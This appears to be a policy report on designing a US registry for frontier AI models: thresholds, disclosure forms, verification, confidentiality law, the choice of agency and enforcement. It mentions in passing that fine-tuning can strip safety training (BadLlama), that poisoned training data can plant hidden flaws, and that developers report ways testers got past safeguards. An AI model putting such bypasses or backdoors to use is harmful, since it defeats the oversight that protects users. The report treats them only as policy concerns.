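They also suggest that cruder measures should carry lighter duties. This is a good argument for using compute in a registry, because the developer of a harmless model that qualifies by mistake would only have to file some paperwork. The argument is much weaker for dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because officials would receive no filing about them.

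Such omissions are becoming more likely. McKernon and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given standard halves every eight or nine months. If that rate has continued since September 2024, a developer could now match a 10²⁶-FLOP model of that time with about 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust, but a tenfold drop in a little over two years would require a large adjustment. Even among the largest models, compute is a poor guide to which are most capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5.

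A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method known as distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this could keep capable models below the thresholds. How much this would damage a registry depends on who does it. If a company distils its own registered model, officials already know about the original and know whom to ask about the copy, but if a different company does it, officials may know nothing about the copy or its maker.

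The computing power a model uses while answering also affects what it can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before responding, and it does better on many tasks when it has more time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra computing at this stage could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it, although a model of GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times the usual amount. A threshold that included this computing would also be awkward to apply, because the same model might exceed it for one customer and not for another.

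Small reasoning models show the problem most clearly. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and programming only a few months after o1 appeared. Epoch thinks o3-mini probably used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, under a tenth of the 2024 threshold.

Hadfield's 2026 essay has a related problem. She writes that current open-weight models fall below the definition of a frontier model because they are considerably smaller than GPT-4. By Epoch's estimates, this is wrong for training compute, since Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 used nearly twice as much as GPT-4. Her claim would be true of Llama 3.1 under the 2024 size tests, because the model falls well short of all of them.

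Size is also a poor reason to ignore open-weight models now. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the best of them at cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. The leading open models therefore passed GPT-4 in capability long ago. Hadfield acknowledges that smaller models may need regulation as they improve. If the only aim is visibility, registering open-weight models is perhaps less urgent, because officials can download and test them, though they may still not know what data the models were trained on.

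*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that compute may still be the most attractive of the measures based on cost, but that governments should not use it alone. McKernon and colleagues expected to revise their figures continually and eventually to supplement or replace them with capability tests.

### Registering companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a company's spending, rather than the characteristics of its models, should determine whether rules for frontier AI apply to it. In their sample wording, a company would be covered if it spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, and the membership of that group changes much more slowly than the models do.

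They argue partly that training compute is hard to define. Developers increasingly train models on data generated by other models, and it is unclear whether the compute used to generate that data should count. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved point, so the repeated work might count twice or not at all. If a model keeps learning after its release, all the computing it ever does might count as training. A law could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently, so the same model could qualify in one state but not another.

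They also think that some of the most serious risks come from the company as a whole. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might use a powerful model only internally, to trade on financial markets. Or it might run hundreds of small models together as a team, none of which would have to be registered on its own. They want companies to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities found in models they are training, storing or deploying, and to report major decisions in between. Officials would then hear about internal models, and nobody would have to define what counts as a new model.

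Companies might try to avoid the rules by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* raises a different objection, that thresholds based on company size might cover huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. This objection is strong against a test based on total revenue or staff, but weaker against the $1 billion test, which counts only spending on general-purpose AI. Someone would still have to decide which salaries and chips count toward that spending, so the test would replace some technical disputes about definitions with accounting ones.

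Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried that their approach would leave out too much. It would not cover a company that spent $900 million, or one that built a dangerous model cheaply by distilling someone else's. They think society would still need special rules for the largest developers even if many people had such models, but they admit they have no very good answer for the other developers.

A register that listed only companies would also fit poorly with the rest of Hadfield's scheme, in which officials could suspend a model's registration if the model proved dangerous. Officials would have to suspend everything a company sells or nothing.

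The two approaches can be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, for example, that company-wide rules could apply to any developer that has trained at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes a state law that applies only to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Requiring both conditions spares small firms, but it leaves out a start-up with little revenue and a very large model. A registry meant to show officials who is building what would work better if it required only one of these conditions. Any company over the spending threshold would list its important models, including those it uses only internally, and a smaller company would have to file once it trained a model above the compute threshold.

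## What would developers disclose, and who could see it?

Under the 2024 design, the developer of a qualifying model would fill in a form with eleven headings, and only government officials could read most of the answers. McKernon and colleagues tried to limit the form to things a company already knows. Hadfield's own list is shorter. In her 2026 version, she asks for the model's size and training compute; the amount, nature and sources of its training data; the tests the developer has run; and whatever it knows about the model's abilities and risks.

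### What goes on the form

The developer must be a legal entity, such as a company. It gives its legal name, its registered address and an emergency contact, and lists which versions of the model are on sale and which it has withdrawn. An ordinary company register already holds much of this. The emergency contact is the useful part, because an official who learns outside office hours that criminals are exploiting a model needs to reach someone who can switch it off.

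The developer also says which parts of the model outsiders can download, and under what licence. A company can shut off a model it hosts, but it can't recall downloaded copies. Downloaders can also undo a model's safety training, as BadLlama showed with Meta's Llama 2. Governments might therefore want different rules for open-weight models, and they would need to know which models those are.

Several headings cover what the company built, including the total number of parameters, the average number active in use, the training compute and the number of training tokens. McKernon and colleagues extend the 10 percent margin of error for compute to total parameters, and allow 5 percent for the token count. The company also describes the architecture in enough detail for an expert to tell the model apart from similar ones, but not enough to copy it. McKernon and colleagues concede that companies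 would have a reason to keep this description vague. For hardware, the company reports the total computing capacity of its clusters and names any cloud provider it uses. It doesn't give the locations of its data centres, because a list would help a saboteur.

The 2024 report is inconsistent about training data. Its summary says developers should report where the data came from, but its detailed recommendation covers only the amount and type, with developers ticking boxes such as "text" or "genetic data". It leaves out sources and copyright status at first because AI companies would resist disclosing them. The companies treat their datasets as a competitive advantage, and a full account could expose them to lawsuits.

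This caution now looks excessive, because California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data on their websites. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the summary must cover at least 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted material. The 2024 form would give federal officials less information about training data than California requires developers to make public.

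The remaining headings cover safety. The developer describes how it protects the weights, data and source code from theft. It explains in a few plain sentences what the model is for, and adds any major alternative uses it has discovered. It also says what it monitors after release, what would trigger a response, and when it would tell the government about an incident.

### Tests and updates

Under McKernon and colleagues' proposal, developers would report whatever tests they had chosen to run, with the methods, the scores and, where possible, the result on each question. They would also report any successful attempts to get around the model's safeguards. McKernon and colleagues would not require any particular test, because they consider today's tests immature and worry that the public might take a pass as proof of safety.

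Asking developers for test results gives them a reason to test less. Hadfield's wording reduces this incentive a little, because developers would have to report what they know about a model's risks even if they learned it from a customer's complaint rather than a formal test. The exemption from testing is also meant to be temporary. Once good evaluations exist, McKernon and colleagues would require developers to run them, though not necessarily pass them, to register a model.

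The twice-yearly check of entries is a compromise between quarterly and annual reporting. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024. McKernon and colleagues thought these would keep companies under constant pressure and reveal little more. With annual updates, entries would be badly out of date by the end of the year. The regular check matters most for older models, because a company might relax a model's security years after release without doing anything that required a new entry.

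### A sample entry

Northmoor Systems and its model, Tern 3, are invented. The form might look like this:

| Heading | Northmoor's answer |
|---|---|
| Developer and model | Northmoor Systems, Inc., with its registered address and a 24-hour emergency number. Tern 3, due for release on 1 March 2027 |
| Openness | Closed. Customers use the model over the internet and cannot download any part of it |
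| Size | 3 × 10¹² parameters, of which 8 × 10¹¹ are active on average |
| Training compute | 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, including 20 percent after the main training run |
| Training data | 3 × 10¹³ tokens of text, images and genetic data |
| Architecture | A transformer (the standard design for language models) with 90 layers, which uses part of its network for each token and can search outside documents |
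| Hardware | A rented cluster with a capacity of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and the name of the cloud provider |
| Security | Encrypted weights, which 40 employees can reach |
| Tests | Solved 31 of 50 hacking exercises. Testers got around its safeguards in 12 of 400 attempts. No biology tests |
| Uses | Answers questions and writes software. Testers found that it could also plan laboratory work |
| Monitoring | Software flags requests about weapons, and staff review any account with three flags in a day |

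Northmoor has to register Tern 3 because of its training compute. An official reading the entry would probably notice that the company ran no biology tests, even though it trained the model on genetic data and knows that it can plan laboratory work. The official couldn't order Northmoor to run them, but could ask why it hadn't and warn colleagues who work on biosecurity.

### The case for secrecy and the case for publicity

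In the 2024 design, only approved government staff could read Northmoor's answers. Everyone else could use a web page to check whether Northmoor had registered Tern 3. Business customers would need at least this access, because they would have to check before using the model. The page could reveal models that Northmoor hadn't announced, because developers would have to register before release and a rival could search for them. The agency could avoid this by not listing a model until its release day.

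McKernon and colleagues want secrecy partly to protect trade secrets and partly because some answers would be dangerous if published. For example, a full account of the 12 successful attempts on Tern 3 would show criminals how to repeat them. They also worry that publishing details would encourage companies to race each other and neglect safety. This worry seems weaker, at least for size and compute, because rivals already follow each other's releases closely and Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute.

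They add that a private registry would attract less public scrutiny, raise fewer legal questions and meet less resistance from AI companies. These are reasons to expect that a confidential registry would be easier to set up, but they don't show that it would serve the public better.

Hadfield argues that the registry exists to help the government understand frontier AI, which it can do without publishing what developers report, just as tax officials see a company's accounts without putting them online. If the public should know more, lawmakers can pass a separate transparency law.

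Advocates of public disclosure reply that people other than officials need the information. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, gives the example of an illustrator who wonders whether a company trained its model on one of her drawings. She might learn which datasets to check from California's public summaries, but not from a confidential registry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that disclosure is much more likely to make companies accountable when journalists, researchers and campaigners can use it too. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, calls the companies' control over this information a monopoly in its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a lawsuit over the California law.

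A legal duty to publish also deals with one reason companies keep quiet. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition of the index Wan and colleagues updated in 2025, points out that a developer may not want to reveal its model's limitations while its competitors hide theirs. If every developer has to publish, none is at a disadvantage for disclosing its model's limitations.

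The precedents that McKernon and colleagues cite are mostly more open than their design. The FDA publishes basic facts about approved drugs and keeps clinical trial data confidential. Under REACH, the European chemicals law, the public can see how a substance is classified and labelled but not how a company makes it. An AI registry could do the same by publishing, for example, a model's intended uses, its openness and the kinds of tests its developer had run. Hadfield and colleagues proposed a similar compromise in 2023, protecting trade secrets "while sharing other information with the public." This looks better than near-total secrecy, since it would give outsiders something to check without helping criminals.

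### Could anyone check the answers?

The survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) considers registries as a way to track models that change often. It says it is "not clear what information should be stored in such a registry", or how anyone could verify that information. McKernon and colleagues answered the question about contents two months later, but verification is still largely unsolved.

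Officials could first check the reported compute with arithmetic. For Tern 3, six times the active parameters times the tokens gives 1.44 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that is 80 percent of the total, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁶, as Northmoor reported. If the cluster ran at 40 percent of its full capacity, training would have taken about 52 days, but officials couldn't check this unless a line for training time were added to the 2024 form. They could also ask the cloud provider to confirm the reported figure. A dishonest company could still invent consistent numbers, so arithmetic alone would mostly catch careless errors.

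Proving what data a company used is much harder. In one approach, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes, the developer saves copies of the weights during training, along with a record of the data it used at each point. An inspector then repeats parts of the training to see whether the same weights come out. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* identifies several weaknesses in a related method that Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023:

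- It can miss a small amount of harmful data, which may be enough to plant a hidden flaw in the model.
- It doesn't work when the developer can't know all the data in advance, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error.
- The developer must show the inspector its data, weights and code.

The last of these conflicts with the 2023 proposal, in which the model and its training data never leave the company.

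Special hardware might avoid the conflict. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a second processor to each AI chip, inside a case that erases the processor's secrets if anyone breaks in. The processor would record how much computing the chip had done, so a company could prove its compute figure without revealing how it trained the model. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed this idea and the replay method as needing research and development.

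*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that test results a developer reports about its own model provide "very little confidence" by themselves. Even if the results are honest, the developer may have changed the model since. Hadfield notes that outsiders who test a model over the internet often can't tell whether the company has altered it, or even which model is answering. A secure part of the chips running the model could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights during the test and again when customers use the model, and anyone could compare the two. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that this method was one to four years away.

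For now, a registry would depend heavily on companies telling the truth, with penalties for those caught lying. Tax agencies also start with what people report about themselves, but they can compare it with reports from employers and banks. An AI registry would have far fewer independent records to compare, and almost none for data and test results.

### Requests, leaks and spies

Anyone can request a US federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court read this exemption broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had requested food-stamp spending figures for individual stores. The Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private.

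Compute figures, architecture and security measures should easily qualify for the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information, provided that the government promises to keep them confidential. Test results are less certain, since a journalist might argue that evidence of a public danger isn't commercial information. Congress could settle this by explicitly exempting registry entries from disclosure under the Act. The exemption wouldn't stop congressional committees from demanding the records. Federal employees who leaked trade secrets could be prosecuted under the Trade Secrets Act.

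Pesticide registration, one of Hadfield's precedents, led to a major case on what the government may publish. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company's secret test data can remain its property after it files the data with the Environmental Protection Agency. The company could claim compensation if the agency disclosed data filed while the law guaranteed confidentiality, but not if the law gave no such guarantee at the time of filing. A government that might later want to publish some registry entries should therefore say so before the first company files.

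xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar property claim against California's training-data law. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He criticised the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). PPC Land reports that xAI had not even alleged that its own datasets were unique. Developers would have a weaker claim against a confidential registry, because their secrets would stay secret.

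Who could see the disclosures depends on how well the government can protect them. In 2015, hackers based in China stole 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, as McKernon and colleagues acknowledge. A thief who broke into an AI registry couldn't run any of the models, because the weights would stay with the developers. But the thief would learn how each frontier developer protects its weights and which tricks get past each model's safeguards. Today, a spy would have to break into every company separately to collect this information. The agency could reduce the danger by reading the most sensitive answers at the developer's offices and keeping only a summary.

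### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that a disclosure law's survival can depend on which of three tests a court applies:

- Under strict scrutiny, the government needs a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law. Few laws survive.
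- Under the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- Under the *Zauderer* test, the government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. Most laws survive.

Technology companies have won some important cases in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked a state law that required social media companies to report how they handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges applied strict scrutiny because the reports made companies take positions on controversial subjects. They suggested that the state could still require a company to disclose its existing policies.

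The same court also blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on the risks their products pose to children because, in its view, the requirement made businesses give opinions about what is harmful. A lower court issued a further injunction against the law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025). The dispute is especially relevant to a registry because California had promised to keep the reports confidential. The appeals court held that the First Amendment still applied to them, which makes Hadfield's comparison with tax less reassuring.

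Judge Bernal's ruling in the xAI case was more favorable to disclosure laws. He applied the *Central Hudson* test, reasoning that facts about training data help customers compare AI products. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on its free speech claim. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

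It is unclear whether secrecy would help a registry in court. Judge Bernal distinguished laws that make a company speak to the public from laws that make it report to the government, and a registry would mostly do the second. However, he treated the California disclosures as commercial speech because they inform customers, which confidential filings would not do.

The wording of the form may matter more. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts rather than judgments, especially on contested subjects. They note that courts have struck down cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk, and scientists also disagree about the risks of AI. A November 2026 ruling on climate disclosure fits their advice fairly well. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions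 from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

By this standard, most of the 2024 form looks fairly safe, because it asks for facts such as Northmoor's address, its token count and its score on the hacking exercises. The form is weaker where it asks a developer to outline its model's "potential safety or security risks" and to describe any ways the model's behaviour departs from its intended goals. The agency could ask for the test records instead and let its own staff draw the conclusions.

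## Which US agency should hold the registry?

In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues suggested three federal departments that could run an American registry. The Commerce Department handles technology standards and export controls. The Energy Department monitors AI safety and advises on technology safety issues that affect federal purchasing. The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. Hadfield and colleagues wanted a secure office inside one such department to run the registry at first, but didn't say which they preferred. Congress could also create an independent agency.

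The agency would need the legal power to make companies file, people who can understand the filings, and a secure way to store them. Ideally it would not also have the job of promoting the AI industry, and the White House would not be able to tell it what to conclude. No candidate does well on all five tests. These ratings are rough:

| Candidate | Power to compel | Technical skill | Keeping secrets | Freedom from promoting AI | Independence from the White House |
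|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce: BIS | Strong for exports, weaker at home | Moderate | Strong | Mixed | Weak |
| Commerce: CAISI | None | Strong, but few staff | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Energy | Little over AI developers | Strong on computing and weapons | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Homeland Security | Little over AI developers | Strong on cybersecurity | Fairly strong | Fairly strong | Weak |
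| New commission | Up to Congress | None at first | Unknown | Strong, if it had no other job | Best of the five, but uncertain |

The Department of Commerce is probably the best choice if Congress wants a registry soon, because it already has an enforcement agency with some power over AI models and a team that tests them. But these are separate offices, and neither could run the registry alone.

### The two offices in Commerce

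The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, so it can forbid a sale abroad, require a licence application and penalise a company that breaks the rules. Commerce issued a new binding rule on AI chips in November 2026 (Dille 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). Earlier that year, it also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which cut off access to them for a time, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

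Export controls would be an awkward basis for a registry, because they apply to technology that leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals. A developer with only American staff and customers might never have to report anything to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Congress would do better to create a separate duty to register and let BIS enforce it.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's team for testing AI models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. The Commerce Department explains that the team recently became CAISSI because President Trump ordered the executive branch in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks, which include signing voluntary agreements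 with developers and leading unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyber-attacks or biological and chemical weapons. Transformer points out that neither developers nor other federal officials have any legal duty to listen to it.

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a House Science Committee bill, would give CAISI a basis in law but no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority. It would also bar every level of government from using what a company shares with CAISI to regulate the related activity. This rule makes sense for voluntary testing, since companies will probably share more if they know the information can't be used against them. It would be a serious problem for a registry, because two of the purposes McKernon and colleagues give for one are enforcing existing rules and designing new ones. If the bill passed, Congress would have to put registry filings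 under different rules from CAISI's voluntary work.

Commerce could divide the job. BIS would collect the filings and pursue companies that don't file, and CAISI's engineers would read the filings. Developers might become less open with CAISI, though, once its staff also worked with an enforcement agency.

### CAISI's staff and budget

CAISI's small staff is widely thought to include some of the best technical people in Washington, according to Transformer. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer also reports that the UK's equivalent, the AI Security Institute, has more than three times as many staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts that staff at roughly 100, so CAISI probably has about 30 people.

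The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calculates that CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest came from a $10 million federal technology loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a limited version of the tasks the administration has given it, and $84 million for all of them. The president requested $27 million for 2027, but officials prepared that request before Anthropic released Mythos.

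Other parts of Commerce have far more money, although they spend most of it on other things. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for BIS and $1.1 billion for all of NIST.

CAISI could afford to run a registry, though it would add noticeably to its work. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. If 30 model families qualified and each official looked after three, the registry would need ten officials and cost $3.5 million a year, nearly a quarter of CAISI's current funding. The actual cost would be higher, because this estimate leaves out computer security, lawyers and any testing of the models.

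Recruiting these people could be harder than paying for them, because AI companies want the same engineers. The House Science Committee's bill would let Commerce hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules. *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Representative Trahan, describes a draft that would also let CAISI pay critical experts more than the standard federal scale. The draft would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI charge fees to large frontier developers. Fees would protect the budget from Congress's annual negotiations, but they would make the agency partly dependent on the companies it oversees.

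### Energy and Homeland Security

Energy is the stronger candidate of the other two departments. It oversees the national laboratories, which have very powerful computers and long experience with nuclear secrets. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required it to develop tools for assessing whether a model's answers could help someone make weapons or carry out cyber-attacks (Office of Senator Reed, 2024). Energy would be a good place to store a registry's most dangerous entries, such as successful ways around a model's safeguards. But it doesn't regulate AI companies, so it would need new legal powers and people to enforce them.

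The best argument for Homeland Security is that many of the likely victims of an AI-assisted attack, such as hospitals and power companies, already deal with the department. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also runs a program that shields from public disclosure what companies tell it about critical infrastructure. Yet IFP reports that CISA still lacked access to Mythos weeks after the model's release, when its hacking abilities were alarming officials across the government. That was partly a failure of the voluntary system, and a registry would at least have given CISA notice that Mythos existed and the results of Anthropic's tests. But CISA wouldn't need to hold the registry to get this information, because another agency could share it.

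The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies have even more experience with secrets. ControlAI, a campaign group, recommends against giving CAISI's work to either, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American AI companies. Senator Ted Budd notes in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) that President Trump's June 2026 order nevertheless gave tasks to the National Security Agency, along with CISA and the Treasury.

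### Promoting the industry and policing it

Commerce exists partly to help American business grow. For this reason, some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to another department, according to Transformer. CAISI is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Another Commerce office, the National AI Center, connects AI companies with federal agencies that might buy their products (Smith 2026, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*). When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025, he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*.

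The Energy Department has a similar conflict. It runs the Genesis Mission, a large program to use AI in science. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* that the program's director has spent months asking Congress for more money. The department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it might have to penalise a company whose help it needed. The same problem arose with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974. The part that did the promoting later went into the Energy Department.

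An agency with a general duty to help AI companies grow could be slow to question a vague filing or penalise a late one. This conflict matters less for a registry than for a licence, because officials wouldn't have to decide whether a model was safe enough to sell. Homeland Security has the clearest advantage on this point, since it has no such duty.

### Independence from the White House

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly in part because Burns had worked at Anthropic. The next director resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The ban may not have been complete, because NIST's website includes an assessment of GLM-5.2,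 a Chinese model released in mid-June.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could change or bury findings to please the industry. Others think being close to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Kratsios had told Congress in January that CAISI would benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

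The Mythos decision better illustrates what could go wrong with a registry. Commerce formally blocked the model, but Transformer describes a struggle over it among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence. If the same people could suspend a model's registration, they could use a paperwork dispute to punish a company they disliked, or overlook the same fault in one they favoured. Moving the registry to Energy or Homeland Security wouldn't help much, because the president appoints and can fire the heads of those departments too.

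ControlAI would instead put CAISI's work under an independent commission modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission. Neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats, and the president would choose the chair. A commission would make it harder for one official to decide a case alone. But President Trump has fired members of several independent commissions since 2025, so the structure offers less protection than it once seemed to.

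A new commission would also take time to hire people and build secure computer systems. The AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* also raises the problem of how a new AI agency would work with existing agencies, which already have authority over many uses of AI. Coordination is manageable for a registry that only collects information, since a bank regulator could still regulate banks' use of AI and ask the commission for the relevant entries. It would be much harder if the commission started making its own rules.

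### What lawmakers have chosen

Congress has not agreed on an agency, though most of the bills choose Commerce. They give the agency the job of testing or overseeing frontier models, the federal work that is closest to running a registry:

- **The 2024 framework.** Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King left the choice open in their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*. One option was a coordinating body that would draw on experts from several agencies, like the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The others were Commerce, for NIST and BIS; Energy, for its computing expertise and laboratories; and a new agency.
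- **The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024.** The same senators and Maggie Hassan chose a new AI Safety Review Office in Commerce, according to the Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.
- **The Hawley and Blumenthal bill, September 2025.** The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Secretary of Energy run a program to evaluate advanced AI. The 2024 framework had already made the case for Energy's expertise.
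- **The Great American AI Act, 2026 draft.** It would keep CAISI in Commerce but, according to Transformer, move it out of NIST so that it could license and oversee private auditors.
- **The AI Security and Innovation Act, June 2026.** It would keep CAISI in NIST and let Commerce study whether to move it elsewhere in the department.
- **The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, 2026.** This Senate bill would also put the centre in NIST, to develop mostly voluntary standards and tests, according to the unofficial site congress.wiki.

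The December 2024 bill proposed the most staff. It would have given the new office 50 technical experts, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*. At IFP's rate, they would cost $17.5 million a year, more than CAISI's current funding.

The 2026 bills mostly build on what already exists. NIST also has a good reputation in Congress. In a 2026 letter asking for more money, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, House members called it "trusted and impartial". NIST earned that reputation largely by writing voluntary standards, and it might lose it if it had to penalise companies.

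### Could a contractor run it?

A government could also pay an outside organisation to run the registry. McKernon and colleagues accept that this can be faster and cheaper, because outside organisations may already have the expertise, but they cite two cases as warnings. US regulators relied on private agencies such as Moody's to judge the risk of bonds, which contributed to the 2008 mortgage crisis. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft, and investigators later blamed failures in that process for crashes.

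Neither case closely resembles a registry. The rating agencies earned fees from the companies whose bonds they rated, and Boeing was checking its own work. A contractor paid by the government would have neither conflict, unless it also worked for AI companies. The better argument against outsourcing is that it would delay the growth of expertise within government. McKernon and colleagues want a "tight loop between those monitoring AI and those writing AI policy". That goal is in some tension with independence, because CAISI's new ties to the White House also bring model testers closer to policymakers.

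The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a middle option, in which Commerce would sponsor a federally funded research centre. This is an outside organisation that works for the government under a long-term agreement and can hire more flexibly than an agency. Private contractors already run nearly all of Energy's national laboratories this way, so giving the registry to Energy could also involve a lot of outsourcing. A reasonable compromise would have officials hold the registry and read every filing, and a laboratory help with specialised work, such as checking a claim about biological weapons.

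### From registry to regulator

A registry office could later grow into a regulator. Hadfield and colleagues expected registration to create "a nucleus of public expertise" and a foundation for any later licensing. If a serious problem appeared, the government could give new powers to people who already knew the models and their developers, instead of staffing a new agency during a crisis.

This makes the first choice of agency more important than it would be for a purely clerical job, because the later regulator would probably inherit that agency's habits. A regulator that grew out of BIS might treat AI mainly as a matter of rivalry with China and pay less attention to consumers. One that grew out of CAISI would have better engineers but little experience forcing companies to comply.

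CAISI's history suggests that the office could also shrink. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. By late 2026, its name no longer included "safety", three directors had left, and it had much less freedom to publish. Congress could make a registry harder to weaken by writing its duties into law, including an annual report to Congress on how many models were registered and which companies had failed to file.

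## How would registration be enforced?

The main registry proposals leave most of the enforcement to customers. Hadfield and colleagues had proposed a ban on unregistered models. In 2024 McKernon and colleagues changed this into a duty for businesses to verify, before using a model large enough to need registration, that its developer had registered it. A business that failed to check could be fined. McKernon and colleagues want the loss of customers to be a developer's main penalty for not registering, and fines to be secondary.

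### One case from start to finish

Suppose Northmoor Systems, the invented company in the sample entry, registers Tern 3 in February 2027, and a bank wants to use the model to answer customers' questions.

1. The agency gives Tern 3 a unique identifier, which it lists on a public web page from the release date, and issues Northmoor a digital certificate.
2. Before signing a contract, the bank's compliance staff look up the identifier and save a dated copy of the result.
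3. In the contract, Northmoor warrants that Tern 3 has a valid registration and will keep it. If this turns out to be false, the bank can claim compensation.
4. In June the agency learns that Northmoor left a dangerous test result out of its filing. It suspends the registration and changes the web page.
5. The bank must stop using Tern 3 or risk a fine. It claims the cost of switching to another model from Northmoor.

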